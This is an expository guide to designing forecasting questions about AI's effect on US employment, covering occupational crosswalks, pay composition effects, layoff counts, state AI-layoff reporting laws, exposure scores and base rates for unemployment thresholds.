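Suppose the old classification counted 100,000 analysts, and the new one divides them into data analysts and market analysts. The first new survey finds 65,000 data analysts. Comparing that with 100,000 would wrongly suggest a 35% fall. If the crosswalk assigns 70% of the old group to data analysts, the starting figure is 70,000, and employment fell by 7%. If it assigns 60%, the starting figure is 60,000, and employment rose by 8%. Whether the occupation appears to have grown or shrunk depends on the crosswalk's percentages, which are themselves estimates.

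The safest approach is to add the two new occupations together and compare the total with the old count of 100,000. This loses detail but requires no assumption about how the old occupation was split. If a question has to be about only one of the new occupations, its writer should name the crosswalk in advance.

Metaculus used a crosswalk to match the 2018 occupations with older exposure scores, which estimate how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. Lightcast, a company that sells labor market data, uses similar conversions to build a continuous OEWS series and says its process fully addresses the Bureau's concerns. Recoding occupations can correct for changing definitions, but it can't recover a sudden drop that the pooling has spread over three years.

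### Measuring change in the mix of jobs

Some claims are about the whole labor market, for example that AI is changing the kinds of work people do faster than earlier technologies did. One way to test this is an index of change in the occupational mix:

D = ½ Σ |share now − share then|

We subtract each occupation's earlier share of total employment from its current share and ignore the sign. We then add up the results and halve the total, because every point that one occupation gains is a point that others lose. The example below has three occupations.

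| Occupation | Share then | Share now | Difference, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Technicians | 30% | 33% | 3 points |
| Care workers | 20% | 27% | 7 points |

The differences add up to 20 points, so D is 10 points. This means at least 10% of workers would have to be in a different occupation to restore the earlier mix. The mix also changes when older clerks retire and young people become care workers instead, so a D of 10 points doesn't mean that 10% of workers switched occupations. Metaculus bases some of its questions on measures like this, citing *Evaluating the impact of AI on the labor market* (Gimbel and colleagues, 2025).

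Like any measure based on shares, the index does not measure the number of jobs. If employers cut employment in every occupation by a fifth, D would be zero. The index also does not distinguish moves into better jobs from moves into worse ones. Settling a question about job losses also requires an employment count.

Random error also pushes the index up, because D can't be negative and errors in different occupations don't cancel out. If nothing has really changed but a survey puts clerks one point too high and the other two groups half a point too low, D is 1 point. More occupations make the problem worse, since each adds its own error. But with too few categories, the index misses changes inside them, such as a company replacing typists with receptionists when both count as clerks. A value of D is hard to interpret without values for earlier periods, calculated from the same survey and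 the same list of occupations.

### Why average pay can rise when nobody gets a raise

Average pay is an unreliable guide to how AI affects wages because it also depends on who still has a job. Suppose a firm has ten juniors earning $20 an hour and ten seniors earning $40, for an average of $30. Five juniors leave and the firm does not replace them. The average rises 11% to $33.33, although nobody got a raise. If the firm then cuts everyone's pay by 5%, the average is still 5.6% higher than at the start.

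| Measure | Five juniors leave | Five juniors leave and pay falls 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay | +11% | +5.6% |
| Median hourly pay | +33% | +27% |
| Average with the original mix of jobs | 0% | −5% |
| Change for workers who stay | 0% | −5% |
| Total pay bill | −17% | −21% |

The median is distorted even more than the average here. It starts halfway between junior and senior pay, then jumps to the senior rate as soon as juniors are in the minority. The same effect can also lower average pay. If AI replaced highly paid lawyers but not cleaners, the average would fall without anyone taking a pay cut.

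National average hourly earnings, as first published, rose by 4.7% from March to April 2020, mostly because low-paid workers had lost their jobs. A question about whether average pay will fall after AI is adopted could mislead in the same way, because the loss of junior jobs would raise the average and make a No more likely.

The monthly payroll survey produces this kind of average. Rainey reported that hourly pay rose 3% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose about 3.7%. Average pay therefore bought less, but these figures alone don't show what happened to a typical worker who kept the same job.

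Two other US measures largely avoid the problem. The Bureau's quarterly Employment Cost Index (third row of the table) keeps the mix of jobs fixed, using weights from OEWS. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Wage Growth Tracker (fourth row) follows the same people over 12 months. It can do this because the CPS interviews each household for four months, pauses for eight and then interviews it for four more. Because the October 2025 interviews are missing, the tracker will have no wages from a year earlier to compare with those of October 2026.

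Neither measure reflects the pay the five juniors lost, because the fixed mix of jobs still includes their old positions and the tracker leaves out anyone who no longer has a wage. A question about workers' total income from employment should use something closer to the pay bill in the last row. The payroll survey includes an index of total weekly pay in the private sector, which rose by about 4.5% in the year to October 2026. The index is not adjusted for inflation, so a question covering several years would need to adjust for it.

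### Sources in other countries

The UK's Office for National Statistics produces the unemployment rate from its Labour Force Survey. It stopped publishing the usual estimates for several months from October 2023 because too few people were responding. It also publishes a monthly count of employees from income-tax records, which covers nearly everyone on a payroll and gives figures by age and industry. The tax records are safer for questions about the number of employees, but they leave out most self-employed people and can't supply an unemployment rate.

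Canada's system is similar to the American one. Statistics Canada runs a monthly Labour Force Survey of households and a separate Survey of Employment, Payrolls and Hours, whose results come out about a month after the household figures.

Germany has better data on occupations than the United States. Employers report each worker's occupation to the social insurance system, and the Federal Employment Agency publishes counts from these records, so a question about German bookkeepers can use those counts instead of a pooled sample. The records exclude civil servants and most self-employed people. Germany also has two well-known unemployment rates. The agency counts people who register with it as unemployed, while the internationally comparable rate comes from a household survey and uses a definition similar to the American one. In 2025 the agency's rate was above 6% and the survey rate was below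 4%, so the answer to whether unemployment was above 5% would have depended on which rate the question used.

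## Job postings, layoffs, payroll records and task data

OEWS can take three years to show a sudden cut in one occupation, and the household survey is too small to track most occupations. Job advertisements, layoff announcements, private payroll records and data on AI use come out sooner, often within days. But private companies control most of these sources, and none covers everyone who has a job.

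| Source | Who controls it | What it records | Delay | A claim it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Indeed, Lightcast | Online advertisements | Days to weeks | Employers will advertise fewer junior accounting jobs |
| JOLTS | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs by industry | About 5 weeks | Finance companies will hire fewer people |
| ADP's monthly report | ADP, a payroll company | Estimated private employment | Days | Private employment will shrink |
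| Challenger count | Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Planned job cuts and employers' reasons | Days | Employers will blame AI for more cuts than last year |
| Worker surveys | Pollsters and researchers | What workers believe happened to them | Weeks | More workers will say AI cost them a job |
| AI usage data | AI companies | What people use one company's AI for | Months | Programming will remain the main use of a given AI model |

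### Job postings

The job site Indeed publishes an index of the number of postings on its US site, with February 1, 2020 set at 100. Lightcast collects postings from many job boards and company websites, merges duplicates and sorts the postings by occupation. Many postings list how much experience the employer wants, so they are one of the few sources of data on entry-level openings.

Duplicate job postings are hard to merge. An employer may advertise one vacancy on its own website and on a job board, and a recruiter may advertise it again without naming the employer. If 1,000 vacancies each appear twice and the software recognizes 80% of the copies, the count is 1,200. If an updated version recognizes 95%, the count drops to 1,050, and postings seem to have fallen by 12.5% even though no employer has changed its plans.

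Some advertisements have no vacancy behind them, because employers leave old ones up or collect résumés for later. Others cover many jobs, such as a single advertisement for 50 warehouse workers. Changes in coverage also affect the totals. Indeed's index falls if a large retailer moves its advertisements to another site, and Lightcast's count rises if Lightcast adds a site to its collection.

The number of job advertisements online also depends on how long each one stays up. If employers post 1,000 a day and leave them up for 30 days, a job site has 30,000 at any time. If AI screening tools help employers fill jobs in 20 days, the site has 20,000, a third fewer, even though employers are hiring just as many people.

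The number of postings also depends on resignations, since many advertisements are for replacements. If 20 people leave a company with 100 employees in a year, it needs 20 hires to keep 100 employees. If only 10 leave the next year, it needs only 10. A fall in postings is therefore weak evidence of a fall in employment, even when the data are perfect. A question that uses postings should be about advertising and name the version of the index, because the companies that publish these indexes sometimes recalculate past values.

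### Hires and layoffs by industry

JOLTS defines an opening more strictly than any job site does. The job must exist, the employer must be recruiting from outside the company, and a new employee must be able to start within 30 days. JOLTS also counts actual hires, so it is the better source for testing a claim that companies will stop hiring.

If a firm with 1,000 junior employees stopped replacing the quarter who leave each year, it would have 750 after one year and about 560 after two. Its hiring would fall without any rise in layoffs.

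However, JOLTS reports data by industry, not occupation. If a hospital hires an accountant, the hire counts under health care. Professional and business services includes law and consulting firms, but also janitorial companies and temporary staffing agencies. Hiring of junior lawyers could collapse and the total could still hold steady if hiring of cleaners rose.

The layoff figures are also broad, including people fired for poor performance and seasonal workers whose jobs ended. The staffing firm 4 Corner Resources (2026) quotes the Bureau's count of 1.9 million layoffs for March 2026, about 200,000 more than in July. Any effect of AI has to be large to stand out against changes of that size.

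### Private payroll records

ADP processes the pay of more than 26 million US workers. The Bureau's payroll survey covers more, about 41 million jobs, or 26% of all jobs. But ADP's records have the advantage of including each worker's age, job title and pay, and ADP can update them every pay period.

ADP's data covers only employers that choose to buy its services, whereas the Bureau picks its sample at random. ADP weights its figures so that the mix of industries and company sizes resembles the whole economy, but weighting cannot correct for differences within each group. For example, small law firms that pay for payroll software may also be quicker to buy AI tools than other small law firms.

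Another problem is that companies join and leave ADP. When a company with 500 employees signs up, ADP's records gain 500 workers even if the company hasn't hired anyone. Researchers can avoid this by following only companies that stay with ADP throughout the study period, but then they miss start-ups and companies that close.

ADP decides who sees its individual payroll records, so outsiders cannot check findings based on them. Stanford researchers have used the records to study young workers, but a bet on employment among 22-year-old programmers could be settled only if someone with access agreed to publish the number. ADP's public monthly report is a safer choice, although it can also change, and ADP suspended it for part of 2022 while introducing a new method.

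The public report can also differ from the official one. ADP estimated that private employers added 76,000 jobs in November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). The Bureau's first estimate for that month, which also counts government jobs, was a loss of 6,000. The gap is smaller than the Bureau's margin of error, so both could be reasonable estimates. The question "Did US employers add jobs in November?" has no clear answer unless it names the source.

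### The Challenger count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is a firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. It has had a separate category for AI since 2023.

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of these cuts to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same release. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report*, 2025).

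| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| August–October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The monthly figures jump around because a few large companies can dominate them. May and November together make up 42% of the year's AI total (CME Group, 2026, lists the reasons for May). A question asked in the summer about whether AI cuts were "rising" would have had a different answer in October than in November, so a question should use the yearly total.

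The share is also misleading, since it quadrupled partly because other cuts fell. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 293,753 of that year's cuts to DOGE, the Trump administration's effort to shrink the federal government. Those were mostly over by 2026, and announced government cuts fell by 92%. All announced cuts fell by 41%, but those outside government fell by only about 23%. If the 2026 total had matched 2025's, the same 142,393 cuts would have been 12% of it.

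Layoff counts like this one record announcements, and CME Group cautions that the count does not separate cuts due soon from cuts planned for later. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. It could do much of that by not replacing people who leave, or it could drop the plan. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) nevertheless describes the announced cuts as jobs already lost, stating that employers "shed 75,321 jobs" during the month.

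Announced cuts are a small part of all layoffs. November's AI total equals about 1.2% of the 1.7 million people whom US employers laid off or discharged in July 2026. This helps explain why, as 24/7 Wall St. noted, new claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, just as announced cuts jumped. Weekly claims are a good way to check for a wave of layoffs, but a graduate who never finds a first job usually can't claim, so the claims data wouldn't show a halt in junior hiring.

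Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, who sees no sign in labor data that AI is replacing workers "en masse". Magrini and the Challenger count can both be right, because even if all 142,393 cuts happened and AI caused every one, they would be less than 1% of the year's layoffs.

### Why employers may give the wrong reason

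As Human Resources Director points out, the Challenger count records the reasons employers give for layoffs, and nobody checks them independently. Employers have motives to exaggerate AI's role. Investors may prefer to hear that AI has made a company efficient than that its sales are weak or it hired too many people in a boom, and a company that sells AI can use its own layoffs as advertising. Other executives may sincerely expect AI to do the work but cut staff before finding out whether it can.

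Employers also have motives to keep quiet about AI, such as avoiding bad publicity, angry employees and the risk of new legal duties. They can often choose another label that is just as accurate. In November 2025, companies gave "restructuring" as the reason for 20,217 job cuts and AI for 6,280. If a quarter of the restructuring cuts were a response to AI, the AI figure should have been about 80% higher.

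Even an honest employer may not know how many layoffs to report as due to AI. A software company might lay off 1,000 people: 300 customer support agents whose work AI now does, 500 people because sales have fallen, and 200 to free up money for AI computing. The company could report 300 layoffs due to AI, or 500 if it includes those made to free up money for computing. If the reporting form treats the layoff as a single event, the number could be 1,000 if AI only has to be one of the reasons, or zero if it has to be the only one.

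Employers' motives for citing AI can also change, which makes trends hard to interpret. In 2026 more companies outside technology began to cite AI, and Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, mentioned consumer goods makers and insurers. The count alone can't show whether AI had started to replace workers in those industries or had become a more acceptable reason to give.

### What workers report

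In *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 employed US adults that the polling company YouGov ran for him in July and August 2026. One question was whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023, for example because it had automated their work. About 3% said yes and 95% said no.

Applied to everyone at work in the US, 3% is about 4.9 million people, roughly 23 times the 214,218 cuts that employers had attributed to AI since 2023. Some of the gap is expected, because small employers rarely announce layoffs. But the survey figure is based on fewer than 40 people who answered yes. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 2% to 4%, and a dozen people misreading the question or guessing wrongly would account for a third of the yeses. Dixon himself notes that workers have trouble knowing whether AI was responsible.

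The survey also left out everyone without a job, which could make the figure too low, though perhaps not by much. The US had about 7 million unemployed people in October 2026. If one in ten of them had lost a job to AI, including the unemployed would raise the share from 3.0% to about 3.3%. Including people who had given up looking for work would raise it further.

The omission matters more for another of Dixon's results, that 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI. People working in new AI jobs were all eligible for the survey, but people who lost a job to AI were eligible only if they had found another one. The results therefore don't show that AI created twice as many jobs as it destroyed.

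Pollsters can interview people without jobs, but they have to decide who counts as unemployed. Only 6% of the unemployed adults in a 2026 Gallup survey said they were out of work because of a layoff. In the official household survey, people who lost a job or finished a temporary one usually make up nearly half of the unemployed. Gallup's group probably includes many people whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics would place outside the labor force.

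### Laws that require employers to report AI layoffs

A California State Assembly committee analysis found that policymakers lack reliable data on when and how AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. Several states have tried to get this data from employers, mostly by changing required layoff notices. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs, and many states have their own versions of the law.

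In March 2025, New York became the first state to add a checkbox to its layoff notice form for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the layoffs. Employers who tick it must then name the technology, according to Entrepreneur. In the first year, no employer reported a layoff due to AI. National Law Review suggests that employers may not know whether an answer is mandatory, what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the sole reason. A question on whether any New York employer would report an AI layoff that year would have resolved No, but that result is very weak evidence that no such layoffs happened.

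California's version is more demanding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on September 30, 2026, and like most California laws, it should take effect the following January 1. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the law applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must report how many layoffs are substantially due to the technology, which occupations they affect, and what kind of AI system is involved. The state will publish a summary every quarter.

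Those summaries could settle a question about reported AI layoffs, but they will miss many layoffs. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law keeps its existing thresholds, which cover workplaces with at least 75 employees that lay off at least 50 within 30 days. A company could lay off 400 people, 40 at each of ten offices, without having to file a notice. The law also does not define "substantial part".

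Earlier drafts of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) reproduces, would also have required employers to report when they permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI. Lawmakers replaced this requirement with one state report on AI and hiring, due by January 1, 2028. Question writers should read the enacted text, because GovBuddy's summary still describes a draft with a 90-day notice period and a threshold of 25 workers.

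In June 2026, New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require employers to estimate each year how many jobs they had eliminated, added or left unfilled because of AI, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) describes the act as the first of its kind in the country. It would cover publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to decide whether to sign it.

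Other proposals are at earlier stages:

- New Jersey's bill would require 90 days' notice of AI layoffs and give the affected workers 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefits. It was still pending in August 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*.
- Pennsylvania, Illinois and Minnesota were considering changes to their layoff notices at that time.
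- Connecticut has enacted a law that orders a study, which will include ways to track AI layoffs.
- In the US Senate, Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require quarterly reports to the Department of Labor, as AI CERTs describes.

A law that requires reporting can change what people report. Under New Jersey's bill, workers would gain from describing a layoff as AI-related, while employers would face longer notice periods and fines of up to $3,000 per worker. The number of reported AI layoffs could then fall because employers chose their wording more carefully.

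### Exposure scores and data on AI use

Task data describe the work in each occupation, before any employer has decided whom to hire or lay off. Most rely on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists each occupation's tasks. An exposure score estimates how many of those tasks AI could help with.

Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and her colleagues devised one of the best-known scores in 2023. They rated a task as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. They put tasks that would also need extra software in a separate group. The score then depends on how much the second group counts. For an occupation with ten tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four need extra software:

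- Counting only direct exposure gives 2 ÷ 10, or 20%.
- Counting the four tasks at half weight gives (2 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10, or 40%.
- Counting them fully gives (2 + 4) ÷ 10, or 60%.

Researchers use all three versions, so "40% of tasks are exposed" means little unless the reader knows which one it refers to. Exposure scores also go out of date as models improve, and they measure what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it.

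Usage data record what people do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic began publishing in 2025, matches samples of conversations with its Claude models to O*NET tasks. It also separates conversations in which people hand over a task from those in which they work on it with the model. The index covers only Anthropic's users, and the company decides what to publish and when.

Its percentages are shares of AI use, so they don't measure how much of the world's work AI does. If 400 of 1,000 conversations are about programming one year and 600 of 2,000 the next, the programming share falls from 40% to 30% even though the number of programming conversations rises by half.

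Surveys come closer to that, because they also reach people who don't use AI. *AI at Work, Quantified* reports that in a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,700 US employees, 13% used AI daily, up from 4% in 2023. A series like this could settle a dispute over how quickly AI is spreading through workplaces. It can't show how much work AI does, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a day counts the same as someone who has it write reports all afternoon.

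In 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked workers about their AI use on ten specific O*NET tasks. It chose tasks that are common in office work, so the results don't show how common AI use is across the whole economy, which also includes much nursing, cooking and driving.

### What "AI does 40% of the tasks" implies for employment

Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and ten tasks, and AI now does four of them. The number of workers employers need depends on three other quantities: the share of working hours those four tasks used to take (h), the share of that time AI saves after subtracting the time people spend checking its work (s), and output relative to its earlier level (q).

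Workers needed = 100 × (1 − h × s) × q

| Situation | h | s | q | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tasks, a lot of checking, same output | 15% | 50% | 1.0 | 93 |
| Quick tasks, a lot of checking, falling demand | 15% | 50% | 0.8 | 74 |
| Long tasks, little checking, same output | 50% | 80% | 1.0 | 60 |
| Long tasks, little checking, much higher output | 50% | 80% | 1.8 | 108 |

AI does 40% of the tasks in every row of the table, but employment falls by 40% in one row and rises by 8% in another. Most of the job loss in the table's second row comes from falling demand, which may have nothing to do with AI.

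Output is the hardest of the three to predict, because it depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, ε. For the long tasks, each unit of output now takes 60% of the labor it used to. If labor is the only cost and the price falls by the same proportion, output becomes 0.6^(−ε) times its old level, and an occupation that had 100 workers now needs 100 × 0.6^(1−ε). That is 77 workers if ε is 0.5, 100 if ε is 1, and 129 if ε is 1.5.

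In practice, wages are only part of the price, so prices fall less and output grows less. Employers may also keep their staff and give them other work, at least for a while. Even a forecaster who knew that AI would do 40% of paralegals' tasks by 2030 would need to estimate all these things to predict how many paralegals would have jobs.

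## Setting a threshold that ordinary years do not cross

A threshold is useful only if the indicator rarely crosses it for ordinary reasons. A question writer can check this with the base rate, which is how often the indicator crossed the threshold in comparable past periods.

### How often unemployment passes 8% or 10%

From January 1948 to November 2026, US unemployment was above 8% in 86 of the 946 months with a published rate (9%) and above 10% in 14 of them (1.5%). These counts are based on the monthly rates in Self's *U.S. Unemployment Rate by President*, which end in September 2024, but no later month came close to 8%.

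All 86 months belong to four episodes, and automation was not the main cause of any of them.

| Months above 8% | Number | Peak | Months above 10% | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–December 1975 | 12 | 9.0% | 0 | Recession after the 1973 oil embargo |
| November 1981–December 1983 | 26 | 10.8% | 10 | High interest rates, meant to bring down inflation |
| February 2009–August 2012 | 43 | 10.0% | 0 | Financial crisis |
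| April–August 2020 | 5 | 14.8% | 4 | Pandemic |

Most questions cover several years, so the share of months understates the risk of a false Yes. Asking the same question about past periods gives a better base rate. There are 74 five-year periods that start in January, from 1948–1952 to 2021–2025.

| Threshold | Recessions that crossed it | Five-year periods that crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Any month above 6% | 12 of 12 | 65 of 74 (88%) |
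| Any month above 8% | 4 of 12 | 25 of 74 (34%) |
| Any month above 10% | 2 of 12 | 11 of 74 (15%) |
| Yearly average above 10% | 0 of 12 | 0 of 74 |

The periods overlap, so these percentages are rough. The 34% depends on four episodes and the 15% on two. Starting from low unemployment doesn't make a rise above 8% much less likely. Of the 27 periods with unemployment below 5% in the first month, 8 (30%) still went above 8%.

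Unemployment was above 8% at the low point of only a third of the last 12 business cycles. Visual Capitalist puts the average at 8.1%, but the pandemic pulls that figure up, so it can mislead as a guide to a typical recession.

Small differences in wording also change the base rate. The unemployment rate for October 2009 is now exactly 10.0%, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics first published it as 10.2%. If the question uses first-published figures, five more periods cross 10%, which raises the base rate from 15% to 22%.

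The yearly average US unemployment rate has not reached 10% since the series began in 1948. The highest was 9.7%, in 1982. A year at 10% or higher is still possible. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb for events that have never happened, estimates the probability by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. With no such years in 78, the estimate is 1 in 80 per year, or about 6% over five years.

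### How far a single occupation moves

To set a threshold for an occupation, a question writer can take two OEWS tables three or five years apart, drop the occupations whose definitions changed, and rank the rest by percentage change in employment. If employment fell by at least 25% in one in 20 occupations of similar size, a 25% threshold has a base rate of 5%. The base rate should come from the same survey as the question, because OEWS smooths sudden changes and other sources may not.

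Some ordinary changes are large:

- Customer service representatives increased by 8.7% in two years, from 1.90 million in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003* to 2.07 million in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*.
- Home health and personal care aides increased by about a third in five years, from roughly 3.2 million in May 2020 to 4.3 million in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).
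- Computer programmers fell by a third in three years, from about 200,000 in May 2019 to 133,000 in May 2022. Over the five years from May 2018 to May 2023 they fell by 48%, from about 230,000 to 120,000.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots can explain very little of the fall in the number of programmers. Some of the fall may reflect employers classifying the same kind of work as software development instead. If someone had asked in 2018 whether programming jobs would halve within five years, the question would have come very close to resolving Yes, for reasons that had almost nothing to do with generative AI.

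### The smallest change a survey can detect

A threshold also has to be larger than the survey's sampling error. OEWS tables give a relative standard error for each occupation, which is the typical sampling error as a percentage of the estimate. Multiplying it by the estimate gives the standard error (SE) in jobs. For two estimates from separate samples, the smallest change that is statistically significant at 90% confidence is:

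Smallest detectable change = 1.645 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If both estimates have the same standard error, this is about 2.33 times that error. The table applies it to a very large occupation, customer service representatives, and a very small one, prosthodontists (dentists who specialize in replacing teeth). The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the May 2023 figures for customer service representatives, and *5 notes on prosthodontist pay, employment in 2026* (Becker's Dental, 2026) gives the number of prosthodontists. The 20% error for prosthodontists is an assumption.

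| | Customer service representatives | Prosthodontists |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2,858,710 | 870 |
| Relative standard error | 0.5% | 20% (assumed) |
| Standard error | 14,300 | 174 |
| Smallest detectable change | 33,000 (1.2%) | 405 (47%) |

An error of 20% is plausible for a count this small. Chmura, a labor data company, cites an official estimate of 1,940 teachers in southwest Alabama with an error of 26%. With errors this large, the answer to a question on whether the number of prosthodontists will fall by 30% would depend mostly on who happened to be in the sample.

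Sampling error is rarely the problem for large occupations. *Customer Service Representatives salary*, a web page that reproduces official data, lists 2,725,930 representatives for May 2024, 4.6% fewer than a year earlier. That drop is four times the smallest detectable change. The estimates for the two years share four of their six survey panels, so the formula probably overstates the error here.

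A statistically significant change can still be ordinary. The increase in customer service representatives from 2003 to 2005 was more than five times the smallest detectable change for those years. The formula also leaves out errors from nonresponse, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes.

### Many occupations, many chances

"Will any occupation lose half its jobs by 2030?" sounds like a demanding question, but it gives chance 830 opportunities to produce a Yes. Suppose each occupation has a 0.2% chance of halving by accident or reclassification. The chance that at least one does is:

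1 − (1 − 0.002)^830 = 81%

With the 22 broad occupational groups in OEWS, the same formula gives 4%. For one occupation named in advance, the chance is 0.2%.

The formula assumes that occupations move independently, but a recession hits many of them together, and a new classification can redraw dozens of categories at once. When accidents cluster like this, the chance of at least one is usually below 81%, but the chance of several is higher than the formula implies.

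Broad groups have another advantage, because reclassifying programmers as software developers doesn't change their group's total. But that total may also barely change when one occupation loses most of its jobs. Computer and mathematical occupations have about 5 million workers, so if all 120,000 programmers lost their jobs, the group would shrink by just over 2%.

A compromise is to require several occupations to halve. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least five of the 830 do so is about 3%, though the real figure is higher because declines cluster. The writer can also exclude occupations with fewer than, say, 50,000 workers.

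The problem also arises when someone picks the largest falls from a table after it is published. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) covers 18 occupations that the Bureau considers exposed to AI. Several had large losses, but the group's total employment fell by only 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025.

### Four kinds of threshold

A writer can set a threshold as a fixed level, a change from a base year, a departure from a trend or projection, or a gap between exposed and unexposed occupations. The table applies all four to customer service representatives in May 2029, starting from the May 2024 figure of 2.73 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a 5% decline from 2025 to 2035, a pace that would leave about 2.66 million in May 2029.

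The three outcomes are invented. In the recession, customer service employment falls by 11% and employment in unexposed occupations falls by 7%. When AI replaces many representatives, customer service employment falls by 14% and employment in unexposed occupations rises by 4%. In the boom, customer service employment falls by 4% and employment in unexposed occupations rises by 8%.

| Threshold | Recession | AI replaces many | Boom |
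|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level: below 2.45 million | 2.43 million: Yes | 2.34 million: Yes | 2.62 million: No |
| Change: at least 10% below May 2024 | −11%: Yes | −14%: Yes | −4%: No |
| Departure: at least 10% below the projection | −9%: No | −12%: Yes | −2%: No |
| Gap: at least 10 points worse than unexposed occupations | 4 points: No | 18 points: Yes | 12 points: Yes |

A fixed level is the easiest threshold to check, and here it gives the same answers as the change from a base year. The answers can differ if the definition of the occupation changes. Suppose a new classification adds 300,000 chat moderators to the category, and their number stays constant. If AI replaces many representatives, the published count is 2.64 million, and the fixed level gives a No. Adding the moderators to the 2024 figure as well shows a fall of 13%, so the change from the base year still gives a Yes.

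Whether employment has departed from its trend depends on which trend the writer picks. Customer service employment grew by about 2% a year from 2003 to 2023. If that growth continued from May 2024, there would be 3.02 million representatives in May 2029, and a 10% shortfall would mean fewer than 2.72 million. A fall of less than half a percent from the 2024 level would then be enough to settle the question as Yes.

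Official projections change as well. For software developers, quality analysts and testers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of 15% from 2024 to 2034, then lowered this to 10% from 2025 to 2035. Halfway through the decade, that is growth of 7.5% or 5%, so a threshold 10 points below the projection is a fall of 2.5% or 5%. A fall of 4% would give a Yes under the older edition and a No under the newer one, so the question has to name the edition. A projection may also already include some effect of AI, so a departure from it measures only the part the Bureau did not expect.

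The gap handles recessions best in this example, but it produced a Yes in the boom mainly because other occupations grew quickly. Its base rate also matters, since exposed occupations may have grown more slowly than others for years. In Bloomberg Tax's figures, total employment rose by 0.8% in a year while employment in the 18 exposed occupations fell by 0.2%, a gap of one point. Five years at that rate would produce a gap of about five points, half the threshold in the table.

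### Low and extreme thresholds

Every recession since 1948 has pushed unemployment above 6%, so a Yes at that level would be little evidence of an effect from AI. A threshold set too high can miss large job losses that AI does cause. Freddie deBoer, a writer who has bet against large economic effects from AI, chose 18% for unemployment. In a comment on the economist Arnold Kling's newsletter, he pointed out that the rate had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI raised unemployment from 4% to 9%, about 8.5 million more people would be looking for work, and a question with an 18% threshold would still resolve No.

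The table below measures the trade-off by how far each answer should change someone's mind. It uses the five-year base rates as the chance of a Yes without mass displacement by AI. The chances with displacement are made up for illustration. Dividing the chance of a Yes with displacement by the chance without it gives the number by which a Yes should multiply the odds that displacement happened. The last column does the same for a No.

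| Any month above | Chance without displacement | Chance with displacement | A Yes multiplies the odds by | A No multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 88% | 99% | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| 8% | 34% | 90% | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 15% | 60% | 4.0 | 0.47 |

With a threshold of 6%, a Yes barely changes the probability of displacement, while a No is strong evidence against it. Raising the threshold to 10% makes a Yes stronger evidence for displacement, but it makes a No much weaker evidence against it, because 40% of displacement cases never reach 10%. Even at that threshold, a Yes would raise a 5% probability of displacement only to about 17%.

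### Several thresholds or a full distribution

The writer can ask about 6%, 8%, 10% and 12% instead of choosing one, and the same statistic settles all four questions. If unemployment peaks at 9%, the answers are Yes, Yes, No and No, which distinguishes a moderate rise from both normal conditions and a catastrophe. The forecasts also have to be consistent, since reaching 12% can't be more likely than reaching 10%.

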